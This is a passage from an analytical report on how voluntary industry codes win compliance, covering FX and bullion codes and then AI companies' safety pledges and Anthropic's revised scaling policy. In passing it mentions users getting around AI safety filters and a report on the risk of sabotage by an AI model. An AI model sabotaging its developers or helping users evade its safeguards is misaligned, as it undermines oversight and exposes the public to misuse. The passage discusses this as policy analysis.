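The study has no comparison group, so it can't separate the Code's effect from the effects of other changes in those 18 months. Technology is the most obvious alternative explanation. Kurt vom Scheidt of Saxo Bank said in Euromoney's *Last-look guidance felt as market prepares for FX code deadline* that hold times were falling partly because firms wanted to show that they followed the guidance and partly because market data was getting faster. The European Union's new trading rules, MiFID II, also took effect in January 2018. They mostly exempt spot currency trades, but banks may have overhauled their electronic trading systems for several markets at once. The largest dealers had also recently pleaded guilty to rigging prices, which gave them good reason to behave better with or without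 a code.

Faster technology could also explain why hold times and reject rates fell together, a pattern Johnson emphasised. *Dynamic slippage control and rejection feedback in spot FX market making* (Barzykin, 2026) models a dealer that decides immediately but receives requests based on slightly old prices. In one numerical example, the dealer had no reason to reject trades when the prices were less than 100 milliseconds old, but began to reject them when the prices were older. A faster connection could therefore reduce rejections even if the dealer's attitude to its clients did not change.

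The narrower spreads also don't quite fit NEX's account. In Barzykin's model, a dealer that can reject unfavourable trades offers a tighter spread because it runs less risk, so a dealer that gave up some of this protection should quote a slightly wider one. If clients got fewer rejections and better prices at the same time, something else, such as competition or better technology, probably helped too.

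NEX also studied only one platform, using its own data, and had a commercial interest in showing that trading there had become fairer. Its head of FX, Tim Cartledge, warned that the industry would probably face long and expensive regulation if it didn't embrace the Code. The published figures don't show whether the ten largest dealers in 2018 were the same ten as in 2017. If clients had moved their business to dealers that rejected fewer trades, the average for the top ten would have improved without any dealer changing its behaviour.

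Later figures suggest the trend continued. Hold times on EBS Direct averaged 12 milliseconds in 2022, according to FF News' *EBS Direct Announces Rulebook Changes to Help Drive Industry Adoption*. In April 2023 EBS Direct cut its last look threshold from 200 milliseconds to 30. Lambert (2023), in *The Last Look…*, asked why the platform hadn't chosen 15 or 20 when the average was already 12. Barzykin, who works at HSBC, writes that dealers now decide as soon as a request arrives.

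An average of 12 milliseconds can hide bad treatment of some requests. A dealer that answers 95% of requests in 2 milliseconds and holds the other 5% for 200 has an average of about 12. The slow 5% might be the requests on which the dealer profits by waiting. The lower threshold should rule out the longest of these delays, so it is more useful than its distance from the average suggests.

Academic research doesn't settle whether the Code caused any improvement either. The work on last look that Barzykin reviews is mostly theoretical. Economists have compared different designs of the price check, valued the dealer's option, and modelled how last look affects fast and slow traders. This work helps explain what a dealer gains from waiting, but a study of the Code's effect would need records of real trades from before and after firms adopted it.

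### What market participants report

In the GFXC's 2023 survey, about 83% of firms thought the Code's effect on overall market functioning had been positive or very positive, 17% saw no discernible effect, and none thought it negative. Most of this approval came from firms that had adopted the Code. "Market functioning" is also a broad term, so a respondent who answered "positive" could have been thinking of settlement procedures rather than trading behaviour.

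The GFXC also asked how often respondents saw particular good practices among their counterparties, and these answers are more informative. The table leaves out firms that said a practice didn't apply to them.

| Practice by counterparties | Always or often | Rarely or never |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate handling of confidential information | 95% | 1% |
| Transparent and fair order handling | 94% | Under 1% |
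| Transparency about how they set reference prices | 83% | 4% |
| Transparency about last look | 79% | 8% |
| Transparency about pre-hedging | 76% | 6% |
| Transparency about mark-ups | 76% | 8% |

The top row is encouraging because the traders in the rigging scandals had shared confidential information about their clients' orders. The weak areas are all practices that let a dealer make money from something the client can't easily see: last look, mark-ups (what a dealer adds to the price for its own profit) and pre-hedging (trading ahead of an order the dealer expects to receive).

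These were already among the weak spots in 2019, and the GFXC described respondents' experience as broadly unchanged since earlier surveys. This suggests that conduct did not keep improving as the guidance got stricter. But clients' expectations may have risen along with standards, so that in 2023 they complained about delays they would have accepted in 2019. The questions on last look and pre-hedging also cover transparency, and a dealer can shorten its hold times without explaining them any better. About half of all respondents rated the 2021 guidance on last look effective or very effective, while a fifth didn't know about it.

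### Did disclosure become clearer?

In 2018, Risk.net's *From BAML to UBS* compared the published policies of 15 banks and found very different practices. Bank of America Merrill Lynch might delay a client's order by up to 50 milliseconds, while Goldman Sachs could, at its discretion, add a delay of 200 milliseconds. Deutsche Bank used an asymmetric price check by default, though clients could choose alternatives, while other banks always used symmetric checks. David Clark, who chaired a trade association for trading venues, said he had never seen the policies laid out this way and that the differences would surprise many people.

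Most of the banks now stated that they didn't trade on requests during the last look window, and Risk.net accepted in *Buyer beware* that the Code had helped clients somewhat. But it found many of the documents vague. Banks often didn't explain when they would add a delay, whether they would tell the client, or how far a price had to move before they rejected a trade. Only the biggest clients could expect to question a bank about its policy, and one head of currency trading called it a "buyer-beware situation".

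Complaints continued after the banks rewrote their policies. Lambert (2021), in *A Glimpse Inside the Strange World of Last Look*, named additional hold times and uneven response times as the two biggest problems not yet fully solved. That summer XTX Markets, a trading firm that had called additional hold time an "invisible tax", surveyed market participants. Lambert (2021), in *Survey Suggests More Clarity Needed on Last Look*, reported that respondents were unhappy with the practice and wanted more prescriptive guidance. XTX was campaigning against the practice, so its survey is partisan evidence, but the GFXC took a similar position in its own guidance a few weeks later.

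The GFXC designed standard cover sheets, on which dealers and platforms summarise their policies, to make disclosures easier to compare. Few have adopted them. According to the GFXC's *Minutes Global Foreign Exchange Committee Meeting* (2026), Zahir Antia of the Bank of Canada told the June 2026 meeting that the barriers included low awareness, the sheets' voluntary nature and their separation from the Code. In the 2023 survey, 42% of buy-side respondents hadn't heard of the sheets, and dealers have little reason to fill them in if clients don't know to ask for them.

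Clients can be suspicious of a dealer even when it adds no delay before deciding on a trade. According to The Full FX's *The Last Look…*, some clients have reported that such a dealer rejected their trade and then immediately showed the same price again. The columnist thought this was a natural result of instant decisions, but the clients questioned whether it was ethical.

Colin Lambert, who has covered the Code since its launch, is more positive about its overall record. In *The Last Look…*, Lambert (2022) judged the Code a success on information sharing and, a little reluctantly, on last look, because the debates around it had made people much more aware of long hold times. He attributed the market's greater transparency partly to the Code and partly to better technology and data, much of it from independent providers. That seems about right, although nobody has measured how much each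 contributed.

### The unsettled case of pre-hedging

The GFXC has made less progress on pre-hedging. A fund that wants to sell $500 million of a currency might ask five banks for a price. Each bank may soon have to buy that amount, so it may sell some of the currency beforehand to reduce its risk. This can help the bank offer a better price. But if all five banks sell, the price falls before the fund has traded, and four of the banks will have hedged an order they never receive.

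Principle 11 of the Code allows pre-hedging if the dealer intends it to benefit the client, takes account of market conditions, and tells clients about its practices. Outsiders cannot easily check a dealer's intention. Some market participants asked for stricter limits, but the committee refused. According to FX Markets' *GFXC sees no changes to code on pre-hedging*, the committee argued that the Code deals in principles and was not meant to fix a size at which pre-hedging becomes acceptable.

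IOSCO (2025), the international organisation of securities regulators, published its own report on pre-hedging across financial markets in November 2025. It recommended that dealers get the client's consent before pre-hedging. According to Linklaters' *IOSCO finalises guidance on pre-hedging*, IOSCO had also explored limits on how much dealers could pre-hedge, standard wording for disclosures, and a duty to share the profits with clients during the consultation, but it left detailed rules on these out of the final version. The report is guidance for national regulators, who will decide how to use it.

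Hemstedt (2025), in *IOSCO Publishes Report on Pre-Hedging*, thought the report added little clarity except on consent. FX Markets' *Will Iosco's guidance solve pre-hedging puzzle?* reported that buy-side firms doubted even consent would resolve their concerns. A client that needs a price from a handful of large banks may feel it has to consent. Eight years after the Code's launch, regulators and dealers were still arguing over what counts as good conduct in pre-hedging, so it is difficult to say whether conduct has improved.

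### Misconduct since 2017

Court cases and fines come well after the conduct they concern, which limits their use as a test of whether trading has improved. Lambert wrote in 2022 that the currency lawsuits then under way largely concerned events from before the Code, and warned against reading them as evidence of current behaviour, though he added that there were still questions over some activity. The case of Mark Johnson, a former head of trading at HSBC, also concerned earlier conduct. A US jury convicted him in 2017 over trades he had made ahead of a client's order, years before the Code existed. Courts overturned the conviction in 2025, largely because of uncertainty about the rules for managing the risk of large trades, as Hemstedt reported.

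The delay also makes a clean record less reassuring. The "Cartel" currency rigging began almost seven years before the first big settlements. On that timetable, a scheme that began in 2020 might not come to light until 2027.

The GFXC also does not investigate breaches, so anyone counting misconduct by signatories would have to use other records, match each fine against the registers, and check that the conduct took place after the firm had signed. FX Markets noted, for example, that authorities had already fined dealers over pre-hedging, but a fine imposed after 2017 may be for something a bank did in 2012. Authorities penalise signatories under the law, and the case may never mention the Code. Vague disclosure or an unnecessary 50-millisecond delay may not break any law, so enforcement records would miss much of the conduct that the Code was meant to improve.

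### Would the signatories have behaved well anyway?

Comparing firms that signed the code with firms that didn't can be badly misleading, because firms choose whether to sign.

In a hypothetical market of 100 dealers of equal size, 40 careful dealers reject 2% of requests and 60 less careful ones reject 6%. Signing the Code changes nobody's behaviour. The careful dealers find it easy to sign because they have nothing to fix, and 30 of them do so in the first year. Signatories reject 2% of requests and the other 70 dealers reject about 5.4% on average, so signing appears to cut rejections by more than half, even though the rate for the whole market is still 4.4%.

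In the second year, clients start asking for signatures, so the other 10 careful dealers and 30 of the rougher ones sign. The average among signatories rises to about 3.7%. A newspaper could report that standards among signatories had slipped, although no dealer had changed its behaviour.

To separate the effect of signing from this kind of selection, researchers would need each dealer's monthly hold times and reject rates from before the Code until well after the dealer signed. They could then compare the changes at that dealer with those at similar dealers on the same platform that hadn't yet signed. Suppose a dealer's reject rate falls from 5% to 3% in the year it signs, while the rate at the other dealers falls from 5% to 3.5%. Technology and calmer markets would have lowered the signing dealer's rate by roughly 1.5 percentage points anyway, so signing might account for the remaining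 half a point.

Even this comparison has weaknesses. Firms take most of a year to prepare to sign, so much of the improvement may come before the signature. Dealers that haven't signed may also shorten their hold times to keep up with those that have, which would make the Code's effect look smaller than it was. Outside deadlines would help with the selection problem that arises when firms choose when to sign. Boge explained that the Reserve Bank of Australia told its trading partners it would stop dealing with them if they didn't sign by a set date. If a bank signs because of such a deadline, a change in its behaviour around that date is less likely to be a coincidence.

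Researchers could also test the effect of the 2021 guidance by comparing dealers that still added a delay with those that had already abolished additional hold time and so had nothing to change. They would also want to know how prices moved after each rejection. If prices regularly moved against clients just after one dealer's rejections, and less often after other dealers' rejections, that dealer may have been leaking or using information about the clients' orders.

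The comparison between signatories and other dealers would have to rely mainly on the Code's early years, because by 2022 dealers that had declared their adherence accounted for 96% of trading volume on EBS Direct, leaving very few others to compare them with. NEX must have held much of the necessary data in 2018, since it could calculate hold times and reject rates from before the launch, but it publicised only combined averages for the ten largest dealers.

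## How did the other market codes win compliance?

Most firms can decline to sign the FX Global Code and go on trading currencies as before. Three other sets of standards grew out of the same scandals: one for precious metals, one for short-term lending between institutions, and one for particular practices in bond, currency and commodity markets. Firms that sign up to any of them make much the same promise as under the FX Global Code, but what a firm loses by refusing ranges from a valuable tax break to almost nothing.

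### Gold traders sign to stay members

The London Bullion Market Association (LBMA), a trade association made up mostly of refiners, banks and traders, published the Global Precious Metals Code in May 2017. LBMA's *Market Standards* describes the code as closely aligned with the FX Global Code.

The association's trading members had to sign the Code from the start. They had until 1 June 2018 to put it into practice and attest to it, LBMA chief executive Ruth Crowell told Creamer Media (2018). When the association revised the Code in December 2022, it told all its members to attest to the new version by the end of 2023, according to LBMA (2022). Members seem to have to sign only once for each version, not every year. In between, they must still comply with the Code "on a continuing basis" under LBMA's *7. 1 Principles*.

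It is slightly unclear which members must sign. Under a footnote in LBMA's *Rules for Members*, the duty applies only to banks, traders and brokers, including refiners with trading arms. But LBMA reports that every member has signed, so some mining or vaulting companies may have done so without having to.

Almost 200 organisations had attested to the code by September 2023, according to LBMA's *Reserve Bank of South Africa Attests to the Global Precious Metals Code* (2023). LBMA's *Annual Report 2025* shows that membership grew from 174 to 189 that year. If nearly all the members had signed by September 2023, only a few dozen non-members can have done so, although the LBMA had invited the whole market. The compulsory rule seems to have brought in nearly all the members, while the invitation added few other organisations.

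Membership is worth most to the 99 firms in the top two categories. An agreement with the UK tax authority lets them trade investment gold and silver at a zero rate of value added tax. At the standard rate of 20%, the tax on £10 million of silver would be £2 million, which a buyer might have to pay before reclaiming it. These firms can also apply to take part in the auctions that set benchmark prices. The other 90 members, called affiliates, get neither privilege, only votes, training, market analysis and the reputation that comes with membership. The threat of removal should therefore worry them less.

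A member that refused to sign would probably get a written warning first. Under its enforcement rules, the LBMA may end a firm's membership if the firm hasn't remedied a breach within six months and its continued membership could bring the LBMA into disrepute. The rule on unpaid fees is stricter, because membership ends automatically after six months, even without any harm to the LBMA's reputation.

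LBMA doesn't seem to check the wording of firms' Statements of Commitment very closely. The standard text in its *Global Precious Metals Code V2* calls the principles "minimum standards of expected best practice". Commerzbank's *Statement of Commitment to the Global Precious Metals Code* (2025), issued well after the deadline for the new version of the code, uses the softer phrase "generally recognized as good practice". The difference probably doesn't affect how the bank trades.

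### Removals for other reasons

The LBMA does remove firms. Euronews (2022) reported that in early 2022 it revoked the membership of three Russian banks, VTB, Sovcombank and Otkritie, after they appeared on sanctions lists. A few days later it suspended six Russian refiners from its Good Delivery List, which names the refiners whose bars the London market accepts. According to Bloomberg Law's *Russian Gold Is Hit With De Facto Ban From Key London Market* (2022), the refiners' new bars could no longer trade in London. The suspension also hurt the refiners outside London, because most bullion banks handle only metal from accredited refiners.

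These cases show that the LBMA can act quickly and that losing its approval can hurt a firm. But they were easy decisions, since Western banks could hardly have kept dealing with sanctioned firms anyway. There seems to be no public case of the LBMA expelling a member for breaking the Code or refusing to sign it.

The closest the LBMA has come to this was in September 2019, when it removed Michael Nowak, JPMorgan's head of precious metals trading, from its board after US prosecutors charged Nowak with manipulating prices, according to a Financial Times report quoted by BullionStar, a bullion dealer. Dale (2023) reported that Nowak was later convicted and sentenced to a year and a day in prison. According to BullionStar, the charges concerned trading between March 2008 and August 2016, so that trading could not have breached a code published in 2017. The LBMA can expel a member for a serious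 offence under a regulator's rules, but in this case it acted against the individual, and only after prosecutors had.

An empty record of expulsions could mean that the threat of expulsion deters every member from breaking the rules. This is plausible for signing the code, because the LBMA keeps a register and can see which members haven't signed. It is much less convincing for conduct, because the register doesn't show whether a member that signed later misused a client's order. The association would have to learn of that from a client, a regulator or the press.

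Refiners have accepted heavier demands than signing a code. The LBMA had planned to require them to disclose, from 2027, where their mined metal comes from and who supplies it in high-risk places, but it moved the start date up to January 2026. All 104 accredited refiners had joined its new reporting database by the end of 2025, and demand for accreditation was at a record high. Soaring gold prices probably explain some of that demand, but an association that controls access to customers can evidently ask a lot of firms without driving them away.

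### A standards board for the largest dealers

The 2015 British review that recommended a single code for currency markets also led to the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), a private body that market firms fund and run. Its Standards fill the gap between regulators' broad principles and their rulebooks. One covers compensation for trading errors, and another covers the process for issuing new bonds.

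Only documents that the FMSB calls Standards bind its members. Members are expected to review their own practices in light of its Statements of Good Practice, but they have no formal duty to adhere to them. Its Spotlight Reviews only discuss emerging problems. One of the six main papers that the chief executive listed in the FMSB's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) was a Standard.

FMSB members must declare their adherence every year, which avoids the currency registers' problem of old signatures. Each member commits to follow the core principles of the relevant Standards and to have internal policies and controls that put them into practice. According to FMSB's *How We Do It*, members decide for themselves which Standards are relevant and have until the end of the following year to submit the statement. Bank of New York's *Statement of Commitment for 2023* (2024) is dated December 2024, almost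 two years after the start of the period it covers.

FMSB's *Member Statements of Commitment 2019* lists 40 firms against the five Standards then in force. Fourteen firms, mostly large banks, declared adherence to all five. Bloomberg, MarketAxess and Refinitiv, which provide data or trading platforms, marked all five as not applicable. No firm recorded a refusal, but the rows for the London Stock Exchange Group and Royal Mail are blank. Neither was a member at the end of 2025, but this is weak evidence of a penalty for leaving the row blank, because Vodafone and M&G had filled in their rows and were no longer members either.

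The FMSB had 52 members at the end of 2025, up from 49 four years earlier. Full and associate members, who must make the annual statement, accounted for 45 of the 52. The most recent round of statements covered ten Standards. Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan, Deutsche Bank and UBS are all members, so the Standards reach a large share of dealing. The buy side has fewer members, with four asset managers and pension investors and half a dozen industrial companies such as Shell and AstraZeneca. The FMSB describes its members as "a significant proportion" of the wholesale market but gives no percentage.

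A firm that left FMSB would lose its part in drafting the Standards and the chance to compare practices privately with its rivals. It would also lose some contact with regulators, who attend meetings as observers. A *Memorandum of Understanding* between FMSB, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority lets the two authorities comment on drafts, but it has no legal force. A former member could still trade in every market and use the Standards, which are free to read. FMSB disclaimed any "oversight or enforcement role" in its *Annual Report 2021* (2022), though it had a committee to hear appeals over abuses of the Standards.

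Membership rules like these also make a signature less informative to outsiders. When firms choose freely, the careful ones tend to sign first. Requiring every member of an association to sign gets more signatures, but each one mainly shows that the firm wants to remain a member.

### Money markets and committee seats

No comparable association backs the UK Money Markets Code, which the Bank of England published in April 2017. The code covers deposits, securities lending, and repo, in which a firm sells a security and agrees to buy it back, much like a secured loan. The Money Markets Committee, chaired by a Bank official, maintains the code and reviews it every three years. Firms declare their support with a Statement of Commitment.

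A firm that doesn't sign the UK Money Markets Code has no trade membership to lose, though it may weaken its standing with the Bank. It is hard to establish how many firms have signed. The Bank of England's *FCA recognises the revised FX Global Code and UK Money Markets Code* (2025), which announced the UK regulator's renewed approval of both codes, gives the number of Statements for the currency code but not for the money markets one. Without that number, nobody can tell whether the lack of a membership rule helped or hurt the code.

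The local FX committees could withdraw membership. After the FX Global Code came out, they made membership conditional on a signed Statement and gave members about 12 months to produce one. A seat lets a bank or fund manager discuss the market regularly with its central bank and influence later versions of the Code. The rule probably accounts for many of the 123 Statements that the GFXC knew of in April 2018, just before the 12 months ran out. It could do little to make other firms sign, because a committee has few seats and most currency users have never wanted one. As with gold, no public case has emerged of a firm losing its place for refusing to sign.

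### When can a body demand a promise?

A body can require a promise only if membership is worth having and the body can withdraw it. The LBMA meets both conditions for its trading members, and the FX committees meet them for a small group. The FMSB can withdraw membership, but a member that lost it would mostly lose influence and the company of other members.

The body must also be able to afford to lose a member's fees. Members' fees provide 32% of the LBMA's income, and with 189 members, the average firm contributes less than 0.2% of the total. The rest comes from accreditation, data and events. The FMSB gets all its income from subscriptions paid by about 50 firms, so losing an average member would cost it around 2%. A large bank may pay far more than the average, but an association with few members has more reason to overlook a breach.

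Finally, keeping the promise has to cost less than membership is worth. A bullion bank that adopts the Code takes on some months of compliance work and perhaps loses a little trading profit, while leaving the LBMA could put it at a disadvantage on every trade. If the Code had required members to close their most profitable desk, many would presumably have given up the tax relief instead.

### What could the Frontier Model Forum withdraw?

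The nearest equivalent in AI is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. According to its *Our mission*, the forum identifies good safety practice, supports research, and helps companies, governments and researchers share information about severe risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks.

The Frontier Model Forum's entry requirements have some substance. Under its *Membership*, a company must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must publicly acknowledge the risks of such models and publish guidelines for assessing and reducing those risks. It must also show evidence that its safety reviews could delay or suspend a release, and that it supports testing by outsiders. Members commit to taking part in the Forum's work and funding it for at least three years.

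These terms give a company a reason to adopt a safety framework before applying to join, but do much less to make it keep one. The criteria require published guidelines but set no minimum strength for them, and include no annual statement of adherence, no warning procedure and no grounds for expulsion. A company could presumably raise its risk thresholds after joining and still meet the published terms.

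The Forum is also badly placed to expel anyone. Its board consists of members' representatives, so a company's direct competitors would have to vote it out, knowing that they might be next. The Forum also depends on members' fees, and if six members paid equally, losing one would cost it a sixth of its income. The LBMA, by contrast, has an independent chair and other independent directors, and losing one member would barely affect its income.

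A company expelled from the Forum would lose its say in the Forum's recommendations and its place at workshops, and would suffer some embarrassment, but it could still train models, hire researchers and sell to customers. The most valuable benefit to withhold might be other members' warnings about new attacks or dangerous capabilities. This would be a strange punishment, because a company that misses a warning may leave its models open to misuse, and the public would bear much of the harm. The LBMA, by contrast, can take away a tax break without making the gold market more dangerous.

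No other membership body appears to control something that frontier AI companies can't do without. They need advanced chips, data centres, electricity and investment, but they get these from individual suppliers and investors, or with permission from governments. An association of cloud providers could, in principle, refuse computing power to developers that won't sign a safety code. Its main members would have to be Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also develop AI models, so they would be judging themselves as well as their rivals. A joint refusal to supply a competitor could also bring a challenge under competition law.

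Even if the Forum could withdraw more valuable benefits from its members, it would struggle to enforce the hardest of the AI promises, the Seoul commitment to abandon a model that the company can't make safe enough. A company would give up far more than a seat at a workshop to keep its model. Membership terms could more realistically secure easier promises, such as publishing a framework on time, explaining every change to it and declaring adherence once a year.

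## Have AI companies kept their safety pledges?

AI companies have signed several safety pledges since 2023, and at least twelve have published safety frameworks, but they have done less well at keeping their pledges. Outsiders could confirm only about half of what the companies promised the White House. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if it couldn't make its models safe enough, before its models reached the capability levels at which the promise would have been hardest to keep.

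### Half marks on the White House commitments

The most thorough check of the White House commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, a peer-reviewed 2025 paper by Wang, Huang and colleagues. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored 16 companies: the 15 that signed in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. A company earned a point if its public documents showed that it had done what it promised. The questions on guarding model weights, for example, were whether the company described its cybersecurity for the weights, ran a programme to detect insider threats, and gave access only to staff who needed it.

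Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 76% and settled the rest with their co-authors. They used only information gathered by the end of 2024.

The average score was about 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest with 13%.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that joined that September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something before the scoring ended, so Wang and colleagues doubt that the first group's two-month head start explains the gap. They suspect that the earlier signers' business practices already fitted the commitments better. The same selection problem makes it hard to credit the FX Global Code with the good behaviour of the dealers that signed it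 first.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The forum may have helped, since it publishes technical reports on how to carry out such commitments. But its members are also the largest and richest developers, with the most staff to write safety documents. Some of the other signatories barely develop models of their own, so a promise to protect model weights is a poor fit for them.

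Weight security had the lowest average score, at 17%. (The paper also gives a figure of 22.9%, but this can't be right, because eleven companies scored zero and none of the other five got more than two points out of three.) Only Anthropic mentioned a programme for detecting insider threats. Companies have a fair excuse for disclosing little here, because a detailed description of their defences would help a thief. That excuse doesn't apply to the commitment to reward outsiders who report flaws, because a reward will attract few reports if outsiders don't know about it. The average for that commitment was 34%, and eight companies scored zero.

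The highest score, 92% for labelling AI-generated sound and images, overstates how well companies did, because half of them didn't make models that produce either and most of those got the points automatically. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84%, which is still higher than the score for any other commitment. All 16 companies also described what their models could do, as expected, since they were trying to sell them.

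A zero in this study means the researchers found no public evidence that the company had kept the promise. The company may have kept it privately, and only one of the eight commitments was to report publicly. In other ways the scoring was generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

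The scores also can't show whether the pledge changed what companies did. OpenAI might have attacked its own models to find their flaws, and published the results, even if it had never promised the White House that it would.

### Twelve frameworks, most of them vague

The twenty companies that made the Seoul commitments promised to publish a safety framework by the French summit of February 2025. Anthropic had published the first such framework in September 2023, and eleven other companies had adopted similar ones by March 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI. At least eight of the twenty therefore still had no comparable framework more than a year after the deadline. New laws that require frameworks may since have increased the number of companies that have one.

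The twelve frameworks are also thin. Researchers scored them on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who is responsible. Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34%, Cohere's lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

Most companies could do much better without waiting for the science to improve, because a company that adopted the best practice of each of its competitors would score 54%, three times the median. It is still a little harsh to hold a new industry to standards that others developed over decades. The most damaging finding is that many commitments are too vague for an outsider to predict what the company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it kept them.

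These scores measure what the companies wrote. Whether they follow it is a separate matter.

### Late tests and a longer deadline

Some of the evidence comes from a company's own admissions. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) lists four ways in which it had fallen short by October 2024, after a year under the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy:

- It completed its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
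- It replaced the tests of autonomy specified in the policy without first updating the policy.
- Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, such as having it reason step by step, so they could have underestimated what it could do.
- In one area, it had not designed the tests to establish the safety margin that the policy called for.

Anthropic concluded that none of these lapses posed more than a minimal risk. It started tracking the gaps in its testing and loosened some of the rules. The next version of the policy allowed six months between rounds of tests instead of three, a change Anthropic said would prevent rushed work.

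A delay of three days hardly matters, and the longer interval may well produce better tests, but Anthropic could double the interval after missing a deadline because it had written the pledge itself. A bank that finds a principle of the FX Global Code inconvenient can ignore it or lobby the committee, but it can't rewrite the text.

A company that discloses its lapses can look worse than one that doesn't, so this episode isn't evidence that Anthropic was less careful than its competitors.

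### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy consisted largely of if-then promises. For instance, if a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). If it couldn't put the required set in place before its models reached the next level of capability, it would pause their development and deployment. Williams and Freund quote Anthropic's summary of the policy, in which it publicly promised to hold back any model that could cause a catastrophe until it had adequate protection.

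The promise had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, which include AI filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Explaining its later changes, Anthropic (2026) said it had built increasingly accurate filters to comply with the policy, and had applied the safeguards even when it couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. This is better evidence of a pledge changing a company's behaviour than anything in the White House study, but it comes from the company itself, which also described the cost as reasonable.

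In the same month, Anthropic made the ASL-3 standard slightly easier to meet by no longer requiring security that could stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting around the filters, and that a theft by one of a few employees would do little to change this danger.

The promise to pause also had an escape clause in a footnote. Williams and Freund explain that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, had a condition that was much easier to meet. Anthropic could weaken its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to press the US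 government to act.

### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic rewrote its safety policy on 24 February 2026. The table compares the main terms of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) with the terms it replaced.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause development and deployment | No general promise to pause |
| ASL-3 protections | Required | Anthropic keeps them whatever its competitors do |
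| Security against theft by governments | Required at a later level | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Two thresholds, the lower one being a model that can do an entry-level researcher's job | One threshold: a model that could fit two years of AI progress into one |
| Plans for future safeguards | Broad standards, mostly undefined | A public roadmap of dated goals, which are not binding |
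| Reporting | Reports on particular models and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months on the overall danger, including from some unreleased models |

In a Risk Report, Anthropic has to explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. It must admit when it considers a model dangerous in absolute terms, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. Outsiders must review a report in some circumstances.

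The changes weakened Anthropic's promises about the future but left its existing safeguards unchanged. However, Anthropic's models were already close to the lower threshold for automated research. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross that threshold, but admitted that this was becoming harder to establish and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold. The timing looks convenient, although Anthropic had by then published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which is close to what crossing the threshold would have required.

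Version 3.0 is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise to give up a model that the company can't make safe enough. The Seoul text allows companies to change their approach as the science changes, if they explain the changes publicly. Anthropic gave a long explanation, but only part of it was about science.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic argued mainly that the danger to the world depends on every developer, so if one company paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace. It also argued that the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic therefore listed what it would do alone separately from what it thought the whole industry should do, and said it could not commit to the second list unilaterally.

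Another reason was that the thresholds had proved much less clear than expected. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that it was high either. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and by the time such a trial ends, more powerful models are available. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but such uncertain evidence is not very persuasive.

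Anthropic also blamed politics. It had expected governments to help with the most demanding safeguards by the time it needed them, but the US government had shifted its focus to competitiveness and growth. Some of those safeguards may be more than any one company can achieve alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research institute RAND, which found that the highest standard of security for model weights was not currently possible and would probably need help from the national security community.

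Williams and Freund add a subtler reason. A company has a strong incentive not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold if doing so could force the company to stop work. A promise to pause can therefore lead a company to assess risks less honestly.

These are serious arguments, but the one about competitors doesn't fully explain the change. The old escape clause already covered a competitor racing ahead without safeguards, and Anthropic acknowledged in the new policy that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic could have kept the promise and used the escape clause if the situation arose.

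Anthropic's old policy required it to keep its own safeguards high, or pause, unless it could point to a competitor that lacked them. The new policy lets it proceed unless it has good evidence that its competitors are careful or far behind. Anthropic can therefore proceed when it doesn't know how careful its competitors are, which matters a great deal because companies know little about each other's safeguards.

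### Promises that depend on competitors

Version 3.0 still requires Anthropic to delay its models in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, which for now means models that reach the threshold for automating AI research.

In the first case, Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, and delay until it has done so or lost its lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that kind of argument. It must then delay until it matches their overall level of safety.

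Anthropic also promises that if a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but it won't necessarily delay anything.

Suppose two competitors are each three months behind Anthropic, one with excellent safeguards and the other with poor ones. Anthropic probably has no significant lead, so the first promise doesn't apply. The second applies only if all competitors are careful, so one careless competitor is enough to rule it out. This is roughly the situation Anthropic says it fears, yet nothing in the policy would oblige the company to slow down.

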